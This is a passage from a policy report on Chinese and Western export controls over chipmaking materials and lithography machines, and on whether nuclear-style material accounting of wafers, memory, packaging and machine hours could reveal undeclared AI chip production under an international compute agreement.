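Licensing also lets the Chinese government require applicants to disclose their supply chains and end users, which the USCC says helps it find further points of leverage. Treaty inspectors would want much the same information. The October 2025 rules added case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chips. China has also tried to prevent stockpiling by warning foreign companies that it would cut them off if they built up reserves of rare earths, but a seller without access to its customers' plants can enforce such a rule only roughly.

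### Indium phosphide and slow licences

The control most directly related to AI concerns indium phosphide, which is used in the lasers that send data between servers as light. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) identifies the February 2025 rule as Announcement No. 10. The rule covers indium phosphide itself, two indium compounds that manufacturers use to make devices from it, and the production technology.

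The rule requires a licence rather than banning exports, so its effect depends on how fast officials process applications. The Chinese subsidiary of AXT, the world's second-largest producer of indium phosphide wafers, did not receive an export permit until June 2025, four months after the rule took effect, and still had a large backlog of orders a year later. Chen and Mo (2026), in *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, report that the average price of a six-inch wafer rose by 250 per cent to $5,000, which implies an earlier price of about $1,400.

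As with tungsten hexafluoride, demand from AI companies was rising at the same time, so the price doesn't measure the effect of the rule. Lumentum, an American maker of optical components, had quadrupled its output and was still sold out through 2028. The Japanese producer Sumitomo reported no effect on its own production.

The head of Coherent, another American optics company, joined Trump's delegation to China in May 2026 partly to raise the delays, according to Chen and Mo. Later that month China began approving a new batch of exports. Han (2026), in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*, reports that companies in the supply chain found the relief limited. The timing suggests that officials were using the licences as leverage, but the delays could also have been slow paperwork that coincided with the summit by chance.

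American buyers responded both by planning more production at home and by placing large orders with Chinese suppliers. Coherent said that it would double its indium phosphide capacity in Texas in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. In November 2026, a Chinese company agreed to supply Coherent's European factories for three years for $601 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*. A few days earlier, a second American company had placed a large order with another Chinese supplier, according to Yicai Global's *Yunnan Germanium Soars by Limit After Securing Large Indium Phosphide Order*. Analysts estimate that a new plant takes two to three years to open, so a buyer that wants lasers in 2027 may have to depend more on China while it prepares to end that dependence.

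Jutta Meier, who runs the Welsh chipmaker IQE, said in an interview summarised in *China has 70% of a material AI needs, IQE's CEO warns* (2026) that a change in Chinese licensing policy would still affect the company, even though it buys from several suppliers. The 70 per cent in the headline is China's share of the metal indium, not of finished indium phosphide wafers. The shortage had raised costs and caused delays, but IQE was still operating and its revenue had just risen by 40 per cent.

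Delaying export licences suits a government that wants to bargain, since officials can slow down or speed up approvals from week to week and deny doing either. That also makes delays a bad penalty for breaking an agreement, because the offender needs to know what it is being punished for and what it must do to get its supplies back.

### Western controls on chipmaking machines

The longest-running restriction on a chip input is the ban on selling EUV machines to China, which the Dutch government has enforced since 2019. Khan's 2021 paper sets out options for adding to the ban as a decision tree, in which the choice depends on which allies cooperate.

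- The simplest option was to control lithography only. That meant EUV machines and also immersion machines, the most capable kind of deep ultraviolet machine, which print through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. It required only the Netherlands and Japan.
- If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could control other equipment, such as tools for etching and inspection. Khan expected this to work for a shorter time, because Chinese toolmakers had better prospects there.
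- If everyone cooperated, they could control all the equipment chokepoints. That would protect against a Chinese breakthrough in lithography, and the United States would share the cost by restricting its own companies.
- Controls on photomasks, photoresists and mask-making tools would come on top of any of these.
- The United States could also stop its software companies from working with Chinese fabs.

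The effect on China's chip costs depended on how old a machine the allies were willing to ban. Khan estimated that if China could make nothing better than 7-nanometre chips, those would cost less than twice as much as the best 5-nanometre chips for the same performance. If China could make only chips older than the 28-nanometre generation, they would cost about 13 times as much. A ban on EUV machines alone gives only the smaller increase. The larger one required banning immersion machines before China had bought many of them.

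Export controls on immersion lithography machines came too late to prevent China from acquiring many of them. The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking tools in October 2022 and reached an informal agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to most of the relevant immersion machines until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 machines. These machines last for many years, so the stock built up during the two-year gap may outlive the controls.

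Immersion machines can replace EUV because a fab can build up a fine pattern in several passes. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure (half the distance between repeating lines) is

*R* = *k*₁λ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the lens collects, and *k*₁ depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine has λ = 193 nm and NA = 1.35, so *R* is at least 36 nm and the lines repeat every 71 nm or so. A technique called quadruple patterning turns each printed line into four, which brings the limit down to about 18 nm. The finest lines in TSMC's 5-nanometre process repeat every 28 nm. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an analysis of the January 2023 agreement, calculates that immersion machines can make these at a *k*₁ of 0.39, well above the limit. By the same method, even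 the older machines without water could print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre process.

The extra passes cost money and cause defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that its 5-nanometre process is 40 to 50 per cent more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. If the premium applies to a whole wafer and 75 per cent of TSMC's dies work, each working die costs SMIC about

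1.45 × 75 ÷ 20 ≈ 5.4 times as much.

If the estimate already allows for the defective dies, the penalty is only 40 to 50 per cent, but a government could afford it either way.

The controls have still had a large effect. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's, and say that most of the 800,000 AI accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC had made before sanctions stopped the supply. Some of this gap would exist without controls, since China was already several generations behind in 2019. But no restriction on a material has had nearly as large an effect on a country's chip production.

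A ban on new machines, however, can't enforce a low limit on a country that already has several hundred. Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies. If a wafer holds 60 such dies and only 20 per cent work, that requires about 133,000 wafers. Each wafer might need 110 exposures, including the repeated ones, and Fedasiuk and Torres put the ceiling for one machine at 2.4 million exposures a year. The whole programme would therefore occupy

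133,000 × 110 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 6 machines

running without a break, or perhaps a dozen in practice. Chinese fabs use their machines for many other chips too, but a government that was determined to make AI chips could reassign a dozen of them.

### The gap over photoresist

Fabs use up photoresist every day, so withholding it could curb production on the machines they already have, which a ban on new machines can't do. Khan compared resist to printer ink cartridges and expected a ban on it to shrink China's existing capacity faster than a ban on equipment would. SemiAnalysis went further, claiming that Japan could shut down chipmaking in any country by withholding resist. The January 2023 agreement left out resist, spare parts, servicing and mask-making tools. The analysts wanted resist included because Western governments could not tell which chips China was making on its existing machines.

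Some of this gap may close. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban sales of all immersion machines to China. According to *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous writer @lithos_graphein (2026), the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill in November 2026, and the Senate version would also stop the servicing of the estimated 350 machines already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend a ban on servicing because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides. Servicing is therefore needed repeatedly, much like a consumable, though Chinese engineers may learn to do some of it themselves.

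It is unclear whether Japan has quietly restricted resist exports to China. In late June 2026 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that the four main Japanese suppliers had stopped taking Chinese orders. Neither the companies nor official media confirmed it, and a commentary in 愛傳媒 found that China's imports of Japanese semiconductor resist rose slightly in the first five months of the year, to 21,100 tonnes. The commentary also says that Japan now reviews exports of the best grades case by case and that new orders for one of them have fallen almost to zero. But it relies partly on a Chinese blogger, and it says resist is not on Japan's list of restricted goods. The import figures are inconclusive because total tonnage could rise even if imports of the best grades fell.

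A resist ban would have to be nearly complete. If each exposure uses about two millilitres of resist, the programme of 133,000 wafers needs

133,000 × 110 × 2 ml ≈ 29,000 litres,

or roughly 29 tonnes a year. China imported several hundred times as much from Japan in five months. Only part of those imports would be the right grade, but smugglers would need to divert only a few lorryloads. Resist that spoils within about a year prevents China from building a large reserve, and a fab would also hesitate to use a batch of doubtful origin, because one bad batch can ruin thousands of wafers.

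### Chinese machines and materials in late 2026

The controls have encouraged China to make its own inputs, with very uneven results. Chinese companies have become strong in etching and deposition tools, as Khan expected. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that they make about five deep ultraviolet lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that China's prototype EUV machine has not yet produced a chip.

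Mass production of Chinese immersion machines began in July 2026, with deliveries planned for the same year, according to a single source cited by The Straits Times (2026) in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. However, a separate machine that Huawei supports uses Zeiss lenses of a type sold only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that is right, the lens is harder for China to replace than the machine, but some of these lenses have already reached China.

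A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts, whereas ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production. A working machine also needs mirrors, a stage that moves the wafer and software that aligns them. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are futile.

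In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) use ASML's history as a baseline and expect Chinese machines to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. ASML shipped its first EUV tool in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for commercial production until 2019. Chinese engineers could move faster because they know which approach worked and have more state support, but they lack ASML's network of 5,100 suppliers. If AI speeds up engineering, progress could also be faster than past projects suggest. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's progress. He predicts that by 2030 China will have fully domestic DUV machines, along with EUV machines that are not yet ready for commercial use.

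Chinese materials follow the same pattern, with older grades coming first. 愛傳媒 reports that Chinese firms supply over 60 per cent of the country's demand for the oldest types of resist, but under 5 per cent for the type used at 90 to 250 nanometres. Fabs in some places get a subsidy of at least 10 per cent for buying Chinese resist, and officials consider the share of domestic materials when deciding whether to approve new fabs. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) also reports growing investment in advanced materials. These efforts don't depend on an actual ban. Years of talk about one, along with the example of Korea in 2019, may have been enough to prompt them.

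EUV resist is especially hard for China to develop because a resist maker has to test its product on the machine that will use it, and China has no working EUV machine. The export ban on the machine therefore also protects Japan's lead in the resist.

### Which controls lasted

| Control | Effect on the target's chip output | Effect on the target's own production | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
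| Japan's licences for hydrogen fluoride | None reported | Korean acid replaced most Japanese acid | Lifted in 2023 |
| Japan's licences for photoresist | None reported | Some new plants, several of them Japanese-owned | Relaxed in 2019, lifted in 2023 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | None reported | New projects, mostly small | Suspended, except for military users |
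| China's licences for indium phosphide | None; optical parts ran short | New capacity in Texas | In force, with some approvals |
| American ban on chip-design software for China | None reported in about five weeks | Unknown | Traded for rare earths in 2025 |
| Ban on EUV machines for China | Large | A prototype that has made no chips | In force since 2019 |
| Controls on immersion machines for China | Moderate, because China had stocked up | A few machines a year | In force, and may tighten |

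Governments traded away or suspended several of the controls on materials but kept the ones on lithography machines. This doesn't prove that machines are the better means of control, because whether a control lasts seems to depend at least as much on what the government wants from it as on what it withholds. Japan and China restricted materials to win a dispute, so they had good reason to lift the restrictions once they got something in return. The ban on EUV machines was meant to keep China behind, and nothing China could offer would achieve that. The software ban covered neither a material nor a machine, and the United States traded it away within weeks.

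The difference also has physical causes. Cutting off a material affects buyers within weeks, and supply can recover almost as quickly once the cut-off ends, which makes materials convenient for bargaining. A ban on machines works over years, and a government that lifts it can't easily undo the resulting sales if relations worsen again.

Target countries increased their own production fastest where they already understood the chemistry. Korea had companies that could purify acid and customers that would help them test it, and its acid imports collapsed within a year. China has had no source of EUV machines for seven years and, despite a great deal of public money, still has no commercial machine of its own. Resist for advanced chips is probably harder to replace than acid and easier than EUV machines, but no government has yet cut off a major chipmaking country from it completely and for long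 enough to find out.

### If the target has signed an agreement

All the targets in these cases considered the controls illegitimate and tried to escape them. A country that had signed a compute agreement would have agreed to the penalty in advance. It could promise not to build a duplicate supply chain, and it would have no grounds for a WTO complaint like Korea's. It would also have less need to prepare for a cut-off, provided it expected to comply and trusted its suppliers to do the same.

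That trust would be hard to establish after the past few years. Countries imposed many of the recent controls in response to tariffs, court rulings or other controls, not because of how the target used its chips. A member would reasonably fear that a supplier might invent a violation to win a trade dispute. That member would then want a second source of resist or indium phosphide for its own security, and a country that planned to cheat would build the same factories.

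Supplier countries might also lift a ban too early. The Dutch government would be under pressure to do so because ASML earned nearly $12 billion in China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Khan proposed paying affected companies research grants equal to their lost profits, and an agreement could set up a fund for this. It could also require an independent finding of compliance before supplies resumed. But governments would still control export licences, and the deals of 2025 show that a government will readily trade one restriction for another when its own factories run short of supplies.

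An agreement would help most by providing information. SemiAnalysis wanted to ban all resist shipments to China because nobody outside knew which chips the existing machines were making, but inspectors inside the fabs would know. Suppliers could then keep delivering resist, parts and servicing to every fab that admitted inspectors. A fab that refused inspectors would lose these supplies, even if nobody could prove what it had made, and could regain them by letting inspectors in.

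Suppliers could not repeat the penalty many times, though. A country that has had to qualify another supplier during a cut-off will probably keep that supplier afterwards, as Korean fabs did with hydrogen fluoride.

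## Measurement: could flows of inputs reveal undeclared chip production?

Suppliers could keep delivering to fabs that admit inspectors, but the inspectors would still have to work out whether a fab had made more chips than it declared. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they judge whether a few kilograms of plutonium are missing from a plant that may legitimately handle tonnes. They use material accounting, and the same arithmetic shows which chipmaking inputs are worth counting.

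### How nuclear inspectors balance a plant's books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear plants into areas. The operator of each area measures its whole stock at intervals and records everything that enters or leaves in between. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula for comparing the two as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

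PB is the stock at the beginning, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF is the "material unaccounted for". In the earlier example of a fab with 3,000 missing wafers, the MUF is 3,000.

How inspectors interpret a gap depends on whether the material can be counted. Sealed fuel assemblies can be, so their MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. Powders, liquids and gases have to be measured instead, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters, so their MUF is almost never exactly zero. Inspectors compare it with σ, the standard deviation they would expect from measurement error alone. The IAEA expects σ to be about 0.2 per cent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent for stored waste.

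Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Suppose inspectors raise an alarm whenever MUF exceeds 1.65σ. If nothing is missing, random error will still cause an alarm 5 per cent of the time. For inspectors to catch a real loss 95 per cent of the time, the loss must be 1.65σ above the alarm threshold, or about 3.3σ in all.

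This method can miss large losses at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1 per cent, σ is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The annual balance would reliably reveal only losses of about 260 kilograms or more, enough for more than 30 bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras, more frequent inventories and their own samples. The problem is much worse for silicon, because the legitimate flow is so large.

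### A significant quantity of AI chips

No agreement has defined a significant quantity of AI chips, but the training limits in existing proposals can be used to estimate one. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats used for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, it does about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. The number of H100s needed to break a limit in that time is the limit divided by 4 × 10²¹.

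Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a strict limit on training. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The last column of the table assumes 45 working dies per wafer.

| Training limit (operations) | H100s needed to break it in four months | Wafers needed to make them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 250,000 | 5,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,500 | 56 |
| 10²⁴ | 250 | 6 |

Wafers normally travel in boxes of 25, so inspectors would have to notice the loss of a quarter of a box under the strictest limit and a little over two boxes under the middle one.

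A treaty should probably set its significant quantity lower than these figures, because a violator willing to wait a year would need only a third as many chips, and could combine new chips with hidden old ones. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics, but the number of chips would need regular revision because newer chips do more work per die and better algorithms reduce the work needed.

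Inspectors also need to know how quickly a violator could use what it had taken. The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, but 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A finished accelerator could be in use within days. A logic die takes about 16 weeks to ship as part of an accelerator, and a blank wafer must first spend roughly three months in the fab. Upstream inputs can therefore be checked less often. Inspectors who check blank wafers every few months could still find a loss before any chips made from the missing wafers were in use.

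### Counting all the world's wafers

Wafer makers shipped 14,041 million square inches of silicon in the year to September 2026. This is equivalent to about 128 million 300-millimetre wafers, at about 110 square inches each, although some of the silicon is sold as smaller wafers. The total is the sum of four quarterly figures. SEMI (2026), a chip industry association, reported 3,437 million square inches for the last quarter of 2025, 3,275 million for the first quarter of 2026 and 3,573 million for the second. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) gives 3,756 million for the third.

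The number of dies that fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is roughly

π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*),

where *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For an H100, *A* is 814 mm², which gives 87 − 23, or about 63 dies. Perhaps 40 to 50 of them work.

A 1 per cent error in the world's wafer count is therefore 1.28 million wafers, enough for 51 to 64 million working dies. The world has only about 20 million frontier AI chips, by the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, though some contain two dies. Ordinary growth is also far larger than the error, with shipments in the year to September already 8 per cent higher than the 12,973 million square inches that SEMI reported for 2025.

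The 1 per cent figure may be too pessimistic, because wafers are countable. A wafer maker knows exactly how many it has shipped, and fabs identify individual wafers by a code engraved near the edge. Errors arise mostly inside the fab, where some wafers break and others are used to test machines, then stripped, polished and reused. Inspectors would also draw up a separate balance for each plant, and independent errors partly cancel out when the balances are added together. If 100 equal plants each had an independent error of 1 per cent, the error in the total would be 0.1 per cent. An error of that size could still hide 5 or 6 million dies.

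### Counting closer to the finished accelerator

The error shrinks if inspectors count something that is used mainly for AI. Suppose AI chips need *N* dies a year and take a share *s* of some input. The world's whole supply of that input could then support *N*/*s* dies, so a fractional error *e* in counting it could hide

*H* = *eN*/*s* dies.

The table uses an illustrative *N* of 10 million dies a year and an error of 1 per cent. The shares for advanced logic, HBM and packaging are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The share for substrates is an assumption.

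| What inspectors count | Share used for AI chips | Dies that a 1% error could hide |
|---|---|---|
| All silicon wafers | 0.17% | 58 million |
| Wafers in advanced logic fabs | 12% | 830,000 |
| Package substrates large enough for accelerators | 50% (assumed) | 200,000 |
| CoWoS packaging | 80 to 90% | 110,000 to 125,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 110,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 100% | 100,000 |

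Most of the improvement comes from excluding fabs that can't make advanced logic. Measuring inputs to memory or packaging instead cuts the number of dies an error could hide by another factor of seven or eight. Narrowing further gains little, because even a count of finished accelerators with a 1 per cent error could miss 100,000 dies. Inspectors would do better to measure one plant at a time. If 20 equal fabs made all the world's advanced logic, a 1 per cent error at one of them would hide only about 42,000 dies.

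The table can also be turned round to ask how accurate each count would have to be. Catching a loss of 250,000 dies reliably requires a standard deviation of at most 250,000 ÷ 3.3, or about 76,000 dies. That allows an error of

- 0.7 per cent in counting high-bandwidth memory,
- 0.09 per cent in counting advanced logic wafers, or
- 0.0013 per cent in counting all wafers.

Nuclear plants that handle liquids and powders can account for their material to within 0.2 to 1 per cent. Equally accurate accounts of memory would be about enough to enforce a training limit of 10²⁷ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ would require accounts 100 times as accurate, which is realistic only if every item is identified.

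**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) suits this approach because its stacks are separate objects and only three companies make them. Records from outside those companies would not be enough, since Epoch AI's public estimates for late 2024 left a large part of the supply unexplained. A count of HBM would also miss the AI chips that use ordinary graphics memory or only the memory on the logic die.

Each accelerator needs one **package substrate**, so the number of substrates used tracks the number of accelerators made. Accelerator substrates are unusually large, which helps distinguish them from those in phones and laptops. But large processors for ordinary servers and network switches also need big substrates, and no named source gives the share that goes to AI.

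**EUV machine hours** give a much looser estimate. Suppose a machine exposes 100 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year and an AI wafer needs 15 EUV exposures. One machine could then process 700,000 ÷ 15, or about 47,000, wafers a year, enough for 2.1 million working dies. An error of 1 per cent in its recorded hours would hide 21,000 dies, and the 2,500 dies needed to break a limit of 10²⁵ would occupy the machine for just over eight hours. The machines are much easier to count than their hours, because each is as big as a bus and ASML knows where it installed it. A single missing machine would also be a far more serious finding than a discrepancy in a log.

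**EUV mask blanks** could reveal an undeclared chip design, but they are a poor guide to a fab's output, because a design needs around 15 EUV masks whether the fab prints ten wafers or ten thousand. Masks would be most useful in combination with machine logs. An EUV machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 mm²) at a time, and a die the size of an H100's fills nearly all of it, so each exposure prints one layer of one die. A tamper-evident counter that recorded each exposure and the mask used could therefore give the number of AI dies printed, including defective ones, without revealing much about the fab's other products.

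Epoch AI has already tried something like this for finished chips, using only public information. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Treated as a material balance, this gives an MUF of 4.5 million chips, or 22 per cent. About 1.1 million of those were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of them, leaving about a million. That would be a large improvement on the wafer count, but a million H100s would still be four significant quantities under the loosest of the three limits and 400 under the middle one. Locating chips is also much harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total.

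### What inspectors could do inside a fab

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on discovering secret data centres. Small sites are hard to find, but the chips all come from a few factories. Inspectors would locate every chip once, at the fab or in a declared data centre, and then keep it under observation.

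The same paper describes compute accounting, a form of material accounting for data centres. The operator records what its chips have done and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. A fab's accounts would supply the initial chip count for these records, which can't rule out a violation on chips that only the operator knows about.

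Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This would catch a fab that declared a tenth of what it could make. But if one EUV machine can print 2 million dies a year, the maximum for a large fab would be so high that the fab could easily violate an agreement without exceeding it. They also suggest checking a sample of unfinished chips for the control mechanisms an agreement requires. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly has inspectors check that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays below a maximum number of chips.

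Inspectors could also stay at a fab permanently. Wasil and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed continuous monitoring at certain sites. Inspectors at missile factories watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much harder to stop at a gate because they are so small. If each die is 814 mm² in area and about 0.8 millimetres thick, 2,500 bare dies would fill less than two litres and weigh under 4 kilograms.

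Bare dies are useless without packaging, however, and few plants can do the advanced packaging that leading accelerators need. An inspector at such a plant could check the dies that arrive against the fab's declared shipments. Nuclear inspectors call such a mismatch a shipper/receiver difference, and the IAEA routinely compares what was shipped with what was received. A single government would find it harder to corrupt both the fab and the packaging plant if they were in different countries than if both were on its own territory.

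A fab could hide working dies by reporting them as rejects. If it makes 63 dies on each wafer and declares 40 of them good, an inspector can't tell from the accounts whether the other 23 really failed. Yields vary between designs and improve with experience, so even an honest fab's figures would change from month to month. Inspectors would need to watch the fab destroy its rejects, or test some of them independently.

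Fabs also guard their yields as trade secrets. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. The paper is mainly about tampering with a chip during its design or manufacture. It concludes that no single technique protects against tampering well enough, and recommends stronger checks for chips whose compromise would matter most. A neutral verifier might also suit material accounting. It could see every fab's full records and tell the treaty members only whether each account balanced.

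*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that control hardware should meet the standard the IAEA uses for its seals. A state with enough money can defeat almost any device, but it should not be able to do so without leaving evidence. Counters on lithography machines would need to meet the same standard, and someone trusted by both the fab and the inspectors would need to maintain them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford group that published Ilhan's paper, addresses the wider question. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, it includes both fab inspections and production tracking. One of its conclusions, as summarised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that AI agreements resembling past agreements on sensitive, dual-use resources are about as verifiable as those were. How encouraging this is depends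 on which past agreement is used for comparison.

### Finding a fab that nobody declared

All of these methods require inspectors to know where the fab is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about chips designed to work only while their owner complies with an agreement. Such chips could provide very precise data about themselves, but someone would first have to find the fabs, probably through satellite images and non-technical means such as informants.

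Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret fab to remain easier to find than a secret data centre capable of the same violation. They cite a test in which a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They cite no similar test for fabs, which have different features, such as gas tanks and water-treatment plants.

Satellite imagery and measurements of electricity use could also together help confirm that a known fab has shut down, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests. Measuring how much a working fab produces would be harder. Its air filters and pumps use a great deal of power even when it is processing few wafers, so an extra batch might barely change its electricity use.

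Global totals of inputs could not reveal the small amounts that a small secret fab would use. A fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month with a yield of 20 per cent would make about 150,000 dies a year, enough for 60 significant quantities under a limit of 10²⁵. Yet it would use only 12,000 of the world's 128 million wafers, or about 0.01 per cent. At 110 exposures per wafer and two millilitres of resist per exposure, it would need some 2,600 litres of photoresist.

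A supplier's customer list might reveal an undeclared fab. The fab would have to order wafers, resist, dozens of gases and spare parts, and have them delivered to an address with no declared fab. One unusual order of tungsten hexafluoride would be weak evidence, but a buyer ordering several specialised materials in the proportions a fab would need would be worth inspecting. Upstream records are therefore likely to help find a hidden fab more by showing who bought the materials than by showing how much they bought. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports of equipment or raw materials that exceed the needs of a region's declared facilities, though they acknowledge that domestic production would defeat this method.

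A buyer could hide behind a trading company, so officials would sometimes have to follow the goods. Wasil and colleagues mention an American precedent, Blue Lantern, in which officials check arms exports before they grant a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Such checks are practical for a few hundred suspicious orders a year but would be much harder for every cylinder of gas.

### How a violator might distort the accounts

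The IAEA's list of concealment methods applies to chips with little change. An operator can falsify records by understating receipts or overstating waste. It can take amounts small enough to fall within the expected measurement error. It can also borrow material from another plant during an inspection, replace missing items with dummies, or obstruct the inspectors.

Small, repeated diversions can become detectable as they add up. Suppose an operator removes an amount equal to one standard deviation (σ) of the monthly measurement error every month. After *n* months the missing amount is *n*σ, while the random error in the running total has grown only to √*n* σ. The ratio between them is √*n*, which passes 3.3 after about 11 months. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent from month to month. Constant errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly low or a yield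 that the fab always understates by the same amount, don't average out.

Stockpiles are a more basic problem because the formula begins with the opening stock. If a country hides a year's supply of wafers before the agreement takes effect, those wafers never enter the accounts, and every later balance can still be correct. Delivery records from before the agreement might reveal the hidden wafers, if suppliers kept the records and agreed to share them.

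Recycling makes purchases of helium and neon a poor guide to production. Inspectors could correct for this with meters on the recycling equipment, but then they would have to verify the meters. Purchases of wafers and memory stacks are a better guide, because nobody can recover a blank wafer from a finished chip.

Undeclared suppliers matter most for materials that many companies can make. China now produces almost all of the gases a fab uses, so American or Japanese delivery records would give a very incomplete picture of a Chinese fab. The records would be more informative for EUV resist and mask blanks, because setting up an undeclared supplier of those would be a large industrial project that somebody might notice.

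### What earlier controls on ingredients caught and missed

Several international regimes already monitor ingredients to find out what people make from them. All have had some success, but reports of declared trade alone rarely uncovered a determined government or a secret network.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients, called precursors, into three lists by the risk they pose. Members declare what they make and trade, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, an inspection consists of a tour, a plan, a physical examination and a review of records.

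The trade controls grew out of failures in the 1980s, when Iraq bought precursors from Western companies for the chemical weapons it used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. American customs officers stopped one shipment of potassium fluoride in 1984. But a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas, and a court in The Hague did not convict him until 2005. In 1985, Australia convened exporting countries to coordinate their controls. The shipments to Iraq predate the convention, so they show what happened without compulsory declarations.

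The convention was tested in Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW inspectors then spent years finding gaps in the declaration, largely by taking samples, examining documents and interviewing people. OPCW investigators also concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine is not on any of the three lists because it has so many ordinary uses. A more routine weakness of trade declarations is that exporting and importing countries often report different amounts for the same chemical.

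Chlorine is the closest parallel to silane, helium and ordinary hydrofluoric acid, because the legitimate trade in each is so large that a violation would go unnoticed. The listed precursors are more like EUV resist, which has few buyers and few legitimate uses outside advanced fabs.

The history of nuclear controls shows that balanced accounts do not rule out undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq was building a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Because Iraq's accounts had been mostly correct but badly incomplete, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to a new model agreement in 1997 with wider rights of access.

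Inspectors have also used accounting to catch a violator. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over a few years, so it had probably made more than it admitted. The decisive evidence came from chemical traces inside the plant, which were a record of its history independent of the paperwork. A fab's machine logs, worn parts and waste might provide comparable evidence, although they would be easier to alter than the isotopes in a plutonium sample.

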